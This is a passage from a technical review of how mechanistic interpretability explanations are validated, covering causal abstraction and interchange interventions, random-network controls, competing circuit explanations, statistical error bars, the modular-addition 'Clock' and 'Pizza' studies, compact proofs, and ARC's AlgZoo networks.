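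The results for factual recall are weaker than they look. Li and colleagues used a version of DAS to find where Llama 3.1 8B represents the language of a city, separately from its country, continent, time zone and coordinates. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, but bucketing produced two groups with an IIA of about 98%, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. When both cities are English-speaking, however, the predicted answer after the swap is still "English", so a swap that did nothing would pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment fails to represent language in general. A high IIA within a bucket is informative only if the variable takes different values there, as o₃ does in the first row of the logic table.

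### Alignments that do the computing themselves

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map between activations and variables. Allowing any such map can cause problems, as in a tiny network that receives two bits, a and b, stores each in a hidden neuron, and outputs the value of the first neuron. The proposed algorithm instead computes c = a XOR b and then outputs c XOR b, which equals a.

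We can align the algorithm with the network using the nonlinear map (a, b) → (a XOR b, b). To swap c, we apply the map, replace the first entry of the result with the source's, and invert the map. This sets the first neuron to c XOR b, with c from the source and b from the base, which is the output the algorithm predicts. IIA is 100%, although the network only copies a bit and the alignment computes every XOR. If we use a rotation instead and read outputs above one half as 1, swapping one coordinate gives the predicted output for at most 10 of the 16 possible base-source pairs.

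Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
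- The network solves the task.

The second condition means the map can determine the input from its activation and assign the values the algorithm would compute. The third means it can turn each new combination of values into an activation that produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, because the map needs complete information about the inputs and the network. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

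Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn nonlinear alignments, using small invertible neural networks. In one task, a network had to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), meaning that both pairs contain equal vectors or neither does. When the alignments were rotations, the algorithm that first computes the two equalities fitted the early layers of a trained network much better than the third layer. With the nonlinear alignments, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated which layers held the variables. The most complex alignment reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 80% even on an untrained network. One algorithm, which stores x₁, stayed near 50% with every kind of alignment. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their alignment networks were too small for it.

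In the language model tests, the algorithm for the "Mary and John" task had one variable, recording the order in which the names occur. With a nonlinear alignment, IIA was 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but IIA with an eight-layer alignment was nearly perfect throughout training. With a linear alignment, IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely, though it was sometimes higher.

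One reply is to require that an alignment work on new data. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on different names, the nonlinear alignment failed. This test is easy to run and would have exposed the most clearly spurious matches, but the alignments did generalise to new examples with familiar names, so the result depends on how much the test data differ from the training data.

Another reply is to allow only linear alignments. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant variables linearly. They find the linear results during training suggestive but cannot justify preferring linear alignments in general, and some research indicates that networks store certain concepts nonlinearly. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are small models trained to read a concept from activations, and never agreed on how powerful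 a probe should be. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes restricting the hypotheses instead, by taking them from established linguistic rules. This would exclude arbitrary algorithms, but an overly flexible alignment could still match an established rule to a network that does not follow it.

### Can a linear patch create its own pathway?

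*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that even with a linear alignment, a swap can produce the right output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Its smallest example has three hidden neurons with values (x, 0, x) and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero. The table shows the result of copying values from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

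| Value copied | Hidden neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

To raise h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5, the last patch adds 2 to each. The difference between the runs comes from h₁, which has no effect on the output, but the patch transfers half of that difference to h₂, which does affect the output. DAS could select this direction because it produces exactly the right output.

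Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the "Mary and John" task. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in an MLP that seems to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream. They patched along each direction, then repeated the patch without the part of the direction that doesn't affect the relevant later computation. They also patched the whole component. The figures give the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, where 100% removes the preference and more than 100% reverses it.

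| Location | DAS direction | Without the ignored part | Whole component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminates most of the effect in the MLP but hardly changes the residual-stream result. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original. They also found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, such as one that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such directions may explain why a popular method of editing facts works even in layers that do not seem to store them.

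In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same test to h₃, the direction in the small network that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine. After they removed the part of h₃ that cannot affect the output, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5. This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again, but the suspicious direction then also gives 5. Whether or not we rescale, the test does not single out the suspicious direction in this network.

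Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that activations vary only along the paths that real inputs produce, and that these paths often include directions that later layers ignore. In the small network, h₁ and h₃ are equal on every input, so both hold x. Copying h₃ alone produces (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the genuine and suspicious directions. They answer that attention heads and MLPs are natural units in a transformer, and that the MLPs between two communicating components are unlikely to all contain strong effects that happen to cancel.

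The two sides also disagree about whether the MLP result is a success. Its IIA was only 4.2%, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues see the low IIA as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in the model's preference, because several components may contribute to an answer and three shifts as large as the one they measured would together reverse it. They recommend searching in the residual stream, the only route between layers, and confirming any direction by finding which components write to it and read from it.

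### Checking more than the output

IIA compares outputs, so it may overlook errors in an algorithm's intermediate variables. It also does not test whether the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out are irrelevant. To see how much these limitations matter, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, compared more than thirty measures on ten systems with known explanations. The systems included a gas, a predator–prey population, a compiled transformer and the MOS 6502 processor. For each system, they wrote a correct explanation and some incorrect ones.

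Measures based on matching outputs, statistics or representations did not reliably tell the two apart, but some measures based on interventions did. In six further tests with subtle faults, IIA detected only two of the faults. Méloux and colleagues' own measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six. It averages

D(the explanation's variables after an intervention, the translated state of the system after the matching intervention)

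over random interventions, where D measures the difference. Some of the interventions change several variables at once, and some disturb parts of the system that the explanation ignores. Without these disturbances, the measure missed two of the six faults.

About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the incorrect explanations, but rare errors require more. If an explanation fails on a fraction p of cases, the number of tests needed to detect the error is proportional to 1/p. An explanation that fails once in 10,000 cases would pass 30 random tests 99.7% of the time.

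Méloux and colleagues designed the six faults to expose the weaknesses that CAE addresses, and they supplied the correct alignments by hand. They admit that a sufficiently contrived alignment could still pass. Their framework does require each part of the system to belong to at most one variable, which rules out the XOR alignment above because both c and b depend on the second neuron. But the same requirement rules out the legitimate alignment in which two neurons jointly hold S and w, unless someone rotates the activations first.

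Matching a proposed algorithm is therefore necessary but not sufficient, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also emphasises. The study tries to compare two networks without naming an algorithm. It creates variants of each network by changing components that do not affect the task, then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If they don't, the two networks probably work in the same way. The study tested this on 600 transformers that implemented six known procedures for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Networks with the same procedure scored much higher than networks with different ones. The comparison could let people study a small model in place of a large one. However, it measures resemblance by how well a linear map converts one set of activations into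 the other, so it also relies on an assumption about how networks store information.

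## Control networks, competing explanations and error bars

Sutter and colleagues used flexible alignments to fit an algorithm perfectly to language models that had learned nothing. A high score is therefore weak evidence until we know how the same method scores on a network without the mechanism. We also need to know how many rival explanations would score as well, and how much the score would change with a different sample of tests.

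### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures in research on neural networks. It recommends repeating the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights as a control.

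Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this control to saliency maps in 2018 and found that some maps still look plausible after the classifier's weights are replaced with random ones. Researchers have since disputed what the test proves, and linear classifiers show why. For a linear classifier, gradient × input assigns each pixel xᵢ its exact contribution to the score, wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the pixel's weight. If the image is a white digit on a black background, the background pixels get zero whatever the weights, so even a random classifier's map shows the shape of the digit.

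If a fifth of the pixels are white and two such classifiers have independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero, their maps have a correlation of about 0.58 when we ignore the signs and about 0 when we keep them. Each map is correct for its own classifier, but the outline of the digit is not evidence that the classifier has learned to recognise digits.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights of the same mean and variance. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and measured how well it could use the descriptions to recognise the words that activate each feature.

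For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap between them was wider for small models. The scores fell nearly to chance only when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector, so that nothing in the input consistently identified the word.

One feature of a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automated description of this feature was people or entities with authority over something.

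Features like this can exist because a random network does compute something. It gives each word a fixed vector and transforms that vector in a fixed way. Suppose an input is a sum of a few vectors from a large set, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the vectors and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The vectors change, but the same few entries of z stay active, so an autoencoder may still find them. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoder might then describe the random network faithfully. But the structure it finds would come from the text, so the score is not evidence that the network learned anything.

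Heap and colleagues did separate trained models from random ones with a different measure, the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens. This entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models the average entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random models the features kept responding to only one or a few tokens.

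*Dead Salmons* turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. A researcher applies the method to B random networks, counts how many score at least as high as the real one, and computes

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The paper applies this test to probes that try to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random copies. When the probes read parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did significantly better. The vectors for individual words already contain much of this grammatical information, and it survives random layers, so a probe can find it in a layer that contributed nothing to it.

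The interpretation of this test depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Another experiment used a probe to predict the locations of places from a small Pythia model's representations of their names. The random copies kept the trained word vectors, and the probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from these vectors alone and about 38% after the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, and only this improvement is evidence that the layers had learned something about geography.

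Researchers can also randomise the explanation instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B while holding some of their weights at or near random starting values. In the headline results, these autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact without disturbing others.

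The closest matches came from a version whose decoder vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so up to 36% of each vector's squared length could be learned. When the decoder vectors were fixed, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the fact-changing score fell from about 0.73 to roughly 0.6 in another. Learning the decoder vectors therefore helps, but it barely changes some standard scores.

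Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. They regard their results as a criticism of current tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

### Counting the rival explanations

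Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* how many explanations of the same network can pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network is small enough that they could list every circuit.

They searched in two ways. In the first, they deleted everything outside a circuit, kept the circuit if it still computed XOR perfectly, and then looked for logic gates that matched its neurons' activations. In the second, they started from a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate variables with an IIA of 100%.

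| Explanations of one XOR network | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Ways to assign logic gates to those circuits | 45,543 |
| Perfect alignments with two chosen formulas | 159 |

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

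Some of these rivals differ only in wording. Two of the formulas that fitted one XOR network were

not (A and B), and (A or B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

These explanations are equivalent by De Morgan's laws, and they can use the same two neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. No experiment could distinguish between them, and there is no need to do so.

Other competing explanations make different predictions that the test did not cover. One circuit in the same network had 24 interpretations, including two that differ only in the output gate. If p and q are the values of the last two hidden neurons, one gives the output as "not p" and the other as "q and not p".

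| Situation | p | q | "not p" | "q and not p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both neurons set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four inputs produce only three of the four combinations of p and q. An experimenter can create the missing combination by setting both neurons to values that stand for 0, and at most one interpretation will then predict the output correctly. Either interpretation is enough for predicting the network's answers, but anyone who plans to edit these neurons needs to know which is right.

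Some competing explanations give the right output on every possible input. In an example from *Dead Salmons*, two neurons A and B both copy a binary input X, and the output is "A or B". If we delete either neuron, the circuit containing only the other still gives the right output for every input. If we preferred smaller circuits, we would reject the circuit that contains both neurons, although both affect the output. We still could not choose between the two single-neuron circuits, because they are symmetric.

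Intervening on the neurons shows which circuit is correct. If we set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both neurons. GPT-2's backup name mover heads present a similar problem on a larger scale.

Adding interventions can never increase the number of explanations that fit exactly, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations. Swapping values does not always distinguish them. In Méloux and colleagues' example, the first formula above also had an IIA of 100% when "A or B" was assigned to a different neuron, so the swaps did not show where the network computes "A or B".

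Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. Likewise, an explanation meant for prediction or control may need no further justification if rival explanations predict the same results for every intervention its users care about. A researcher who wants the one true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others.

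The differences between the copying circuits in Pythia seem harmless, since circuits with different connections worked equally well on each other's data. But the test could have missed a small difference in performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculate that it had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own type of words only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

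### An explanation as an estimate

*Dead Salmons* proposes to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first chooses a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of the error in an answer. The questions can include what happens after an intervention. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

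where the average is over questions q drawn from μ. For example, if the questions are interchange interventions and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, IIA is 1 − L(e).

The researcher should report the smallest achievable error, how much the result varies between samples and repeated searches, and how it compares with random controls. If several explanations fit equally well, the researcher should report all of them. The proposal exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. It cannot prevent researchers from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation, but it would make the choice visible to readers.

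Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, works out the error bars for tests that involve interventions. Suppose each of n tests gives a score between 0 and 1. If the researcher fixes n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one. For 5,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.019. In practice, researchers often look at the results as they come in and stop when these seem convincing, which gives chance more opportunities to mislead them. Asiaee therefore divides the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points, so that the interval stays valid whenever the researcher stops. The margin after 5,000 tests then grows to 0.046.

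A second method gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the true average is m. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(score − m)

where λ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before the test. If m is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. We can therefore reject every m against which the gambler does reach 20 dollars, and the remaining values form the interval.

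Asiaee used both methods to compare simplified versions of a digit classifier. Each version kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. One replaced the removed neurons with linear combinations of the others, and another simply kept a random half. Asiaee swapped internal values between images and checked whether each version still gave the same answer as the original network after the matching swap. The first version disagreed with the original 3.3 percentage points less often than the random half.

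With the first method, the margin of error on this difference was 6.7 points, so the true difference could be anything from 10.0 points in favour of the first version to 3.4 points against it. The betting method reduced the margin to 1.6 points, giving an interval of 1.7 to 4.9 points in favour of the first version, which excludes zero. In Asiaee's own checks, the betting intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of runs, at worst slightly below the 95% used in the other experiments.

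The scores also depended heavily on the intervention. The next table gives the share of tests in which each version agreed with the original, at two probabilities of swapping each neuron. The third version kept the 256 neurons whose activations varied most.

| Version | Swap probability 0.1 | Swap probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most variable neurons | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Linear replacement | 0.984 | 0.559 |
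| Random half | 0.954 | 0.521 |

Even a random choice of neurons reaches 0.954 in the first column, so a score of 0.95 under mild swaps is poor evidence that a method has found the right ones. Someone who reported only that column could still claim high fidelity for all three. More tests would narrow the error bars but would not make a high score under mild swaps better evidence.

Asiaee also copied a circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run of GPT-2 small and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name in the "Mary and John" task returned. After 2,000 tests, a circuit of 13 heads restored 97.2% of the preference on average, and a circuit of only three name-mover heads restored 96.4%. Each figure has a margin of error, calculated by a betting method, of about half a percentage point. Asiaee distinguishes estimating such a quantity from identifying the causal structure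 behind it. Both estimates are precise, but they do not show whether the other ten heads belong in the explanation.

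## Networks that have been described completely, and networks trained to be describable

The most complete explanations so far describe small networks trained on tasks with a known rule, where researchers can test every possible input. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are only 12,769 possible input pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly too.

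### Addition as rotation

A clock adds modulo 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock, the hand points to 1. The network also places numbers on a circle, but it uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Nanda and colleagues describe the algorithm in three steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
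2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values to find the position of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output matrices give every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

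For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, each step around the circle is 72 degrees. The number 3 has the coordinates (−0.809, −0.588) and 4 has (0.309, −0.951). The formulas in step 2 give (−0.809, 0.588), which is the position of 2. The scores are cos(2π(7 − c)/5):

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

With a modulus of 113, a single circle would barely separate the correct answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answer, which scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because a number close to the correct answer on one circle is usually far from it on another.

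### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies in the weights. A Fourier transform, which splits the embedding matrix into waves, shows only six frequencies with substantial amplitude, and later parts of the network use five of them. The matrix that turns the neurons' activations into scores differs by less than 0.55% from one built only from sines and cosines of those five frequencies.

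The activations fit the algorithm less exactly. The output matrix uses the neuron activations along ten directions, one sine and one cosine per frequency. Along each direction, the corresponding cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explains 93–98% of the variance in the activations. The predicted sum of cosines explains 95% of the variance in the final scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

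Ablations then tested whether the network needs the parts that the algorithm leaves out. The original loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Change to the network | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their fitted formulas | Rises by 3% |
| Remove all waves from the scores except those of the five frequencies | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output matrix reads | Falls by 50% |
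| Remove those ten directions | Rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |

The drops in loss are strong evidence that the described mechanism produces the network's answers, because the network performs better without the rest. But the simplified network is more confident in the right answers than the original, so the description is not an exact copy. Predicting the original's confidence, or its rare near-mistakes, would require the discarded 5% of variance.

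### The Clock, the Pizza and later corrections

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a slightly different network seemed to use another algorithm. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and they concluded that it used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The other always gave both numbers the same attention weight, so its attention layer could only average the two points:

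½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average points along half the required angle, or directly opposite. In what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, the MLP doubles this angle, and the score of c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor does not depend on c, so the ranking of the answers is the same as before. The scores themselves now depend on how far apart a and b are. Three sums that all equal 2 modulo 5 show the difference:

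| Sum | Clock score of the correct answer | Pizza score of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.809 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.309 |

To test the prediction, Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza explanation predicted, because those values put the two numbers on opposite sides of the circle and their average at the centre. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because the circles fail at different values of a − b.

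Both studies described what enters and leaves the MLP without showing how the MLP computes it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for the constant-attention design. They start from the identity

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle. Each neuron has its own φ and contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under this curve. In the weights, the phase at a neuron's output is almost exactly twice the phase at its input, as the identity requires. The sum over neurons differed from the integral by only 3–5%.

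Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula explains 98% of the variance in the complete network's scores, while the Pizza formula explains 86%. Most neurons carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which raises the correct answer's score where the main wave is weakest. Someone who compared only the final scores would have wrongly concluded that the network uses the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles but thought they hardly affected the predictions.

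In 2025, two papers argued that the Clock and the Pizza are not separate algorithms. In one of them, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that in networks of various designs, a first-layer neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* before applying the ReLU. The neuron is then active only for a certain group of answers. Neurons with other frequencies select other groups, and the output layer favours the answer that belongs to all of them.

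McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows when remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 10 is the only positive integer below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The network's groups have blurred edges, so it needs several frequencies to separate the correct answer from the others. The number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

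Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025) examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the values entering the neurons of one frequency form the same filled disc, with over 99% of their variance in two dimensions. If attention had already added the angles, as Zhong and colleagues' account of the Clock requires, these values would lie on the edge of a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

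The later papers agree with Nanda and colleagues about the circular embeddings, the small set of frequencies and the approximate form of the scores. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The corrections all concern the steps between the embeddings and the scores, which were disputed for years even though this was the field's standard example of a fully reverse-engineered network. Even in those steps, the quadratic formulas for single neurons may be correct, because they describe activations after the ReLU, and applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves produces products of those waves.

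### Turning a mechanism into a proof

The ablations above measure performance only on the inputs tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without running it on every input. They argue that an explanation that captures the mechanism should make such a proof short.

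Their network reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It is a transformer with one attention head and no MLP. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4. If the largest number is 20 and the other three are 19, the 20 therefore receives 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. If the others are 18, it receives 80%.

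A proof must hold in the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues therefore set each unexplained part to the value that would be worst for the network's performance, and count an input as correct only if the right answer still scores highest. The table gives averages over 151 networks trained from different random starting weights.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
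|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on the related sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full sequence. The third proof needs about 67 million times fewer operations than running every sequence, but its guarantee is much weaker. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention scores more closely matched the explanation, so a tight bound is evidence of faithfulness.

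A loose bound is harder to interpret. The last two rows use the same explanation of the same networks, and their results differ only because of how tightly the researchers bounded a sum. For the modular-addition MLP, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the integral approximation's error was below 48–70%, although the true error was 3–5%. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation because they reward both accuracy and simplicity, but a poor result may be due to the proof rather than the explanation.

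Gross and colleagues identify a deeper problem, which they call compounding structureless error. When they simplified three of the network's matrices separately, each simplification introduced a small error. The worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, so the guarantee became trivial. Suppose that 10,000 errors of equal size have random signs. Their sum is typically about 100 times as large as one of them, but a proof that doesn't use information about the signs must allow for a sum 10,000 times as large. There may be no short explanation of why the errors in a particular network cancel, and in deeper networks the errors can grow over more steps.

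### Checking each step and the whole chain

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, drop the demand for proof and ask for agreement on most inputs instead. They treat the explanation as a program with one step for each chosen part of the network, usually a layer or block. One function translates the network's activations into the program's variables, and another translates the variables back into activations. An explanation has to pass four tests, which Palumbo and colleagues call axioms:

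| | One step at a time | All steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the program's variables with the translated activations | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Insert the program's result into the network and compare the final output | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Each test must succeed with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Both columns are necessary because errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every step passes at ε = 0.05, but the complete program can be wrong on half of all inputs. Palumbo and colleagues note that the original study of modular addition provided only the kind of evidence in the left-hand column.

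They applied the tests to that network and to a new two-block transformer that solves the logic problem 2-SAT. Its input is a formula like "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)", but with ten clauses and up to five variables. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. In Palumbo and colleagues' explanation, the first block reads the formula into a list of clauses and the second tries different assignments. This is feasible because five variables have only 32 possible assignments, although efficient 2-SAT algorithms avoid such a search.

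Attention patterns were enough to interpret the first block, but Palumbo and colleagues had to fit decision trees to the neurons' behaviour to interpret the second. They present evidence that their explanations of both networks satisfy the four axioms, which they regard as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The tests use randomly generated formulas, so they don't show how the network handles other kinds of formula.

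### How small a network can resist explanation

*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed.

For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of running it on samples. The estimate does not have to be a guaranteed bound, so it need not assume the worst about every small error. ARC considers the network fully understood if the estimate leaves little to coincidence. To measure this, ARC adds the surprise, in bits, of the facts used in the explanation to any surprise that remains about the accuracy, and compares the total with how much selection training applied to the weights.

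The three networks that ARC analyses have to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons. For sequences of two numbers, ARC wrote a perfect network by hand:

1. After reading x₀, the two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), and the difference between them is x₀.
2. After reading x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).
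3. The score of the first position is x₁ − x₀ and that of the second is x₀ − x₁.

The first position therefore wins when x₀ is the smaller number, which is correct because the smaller of two numbers is the second-largest. The trained network has ten parameters with the same signs, but its weights are slightly unequal. From these differences, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation used about 40 bits of surprising facts, which is plausibly as much as training had to select for.

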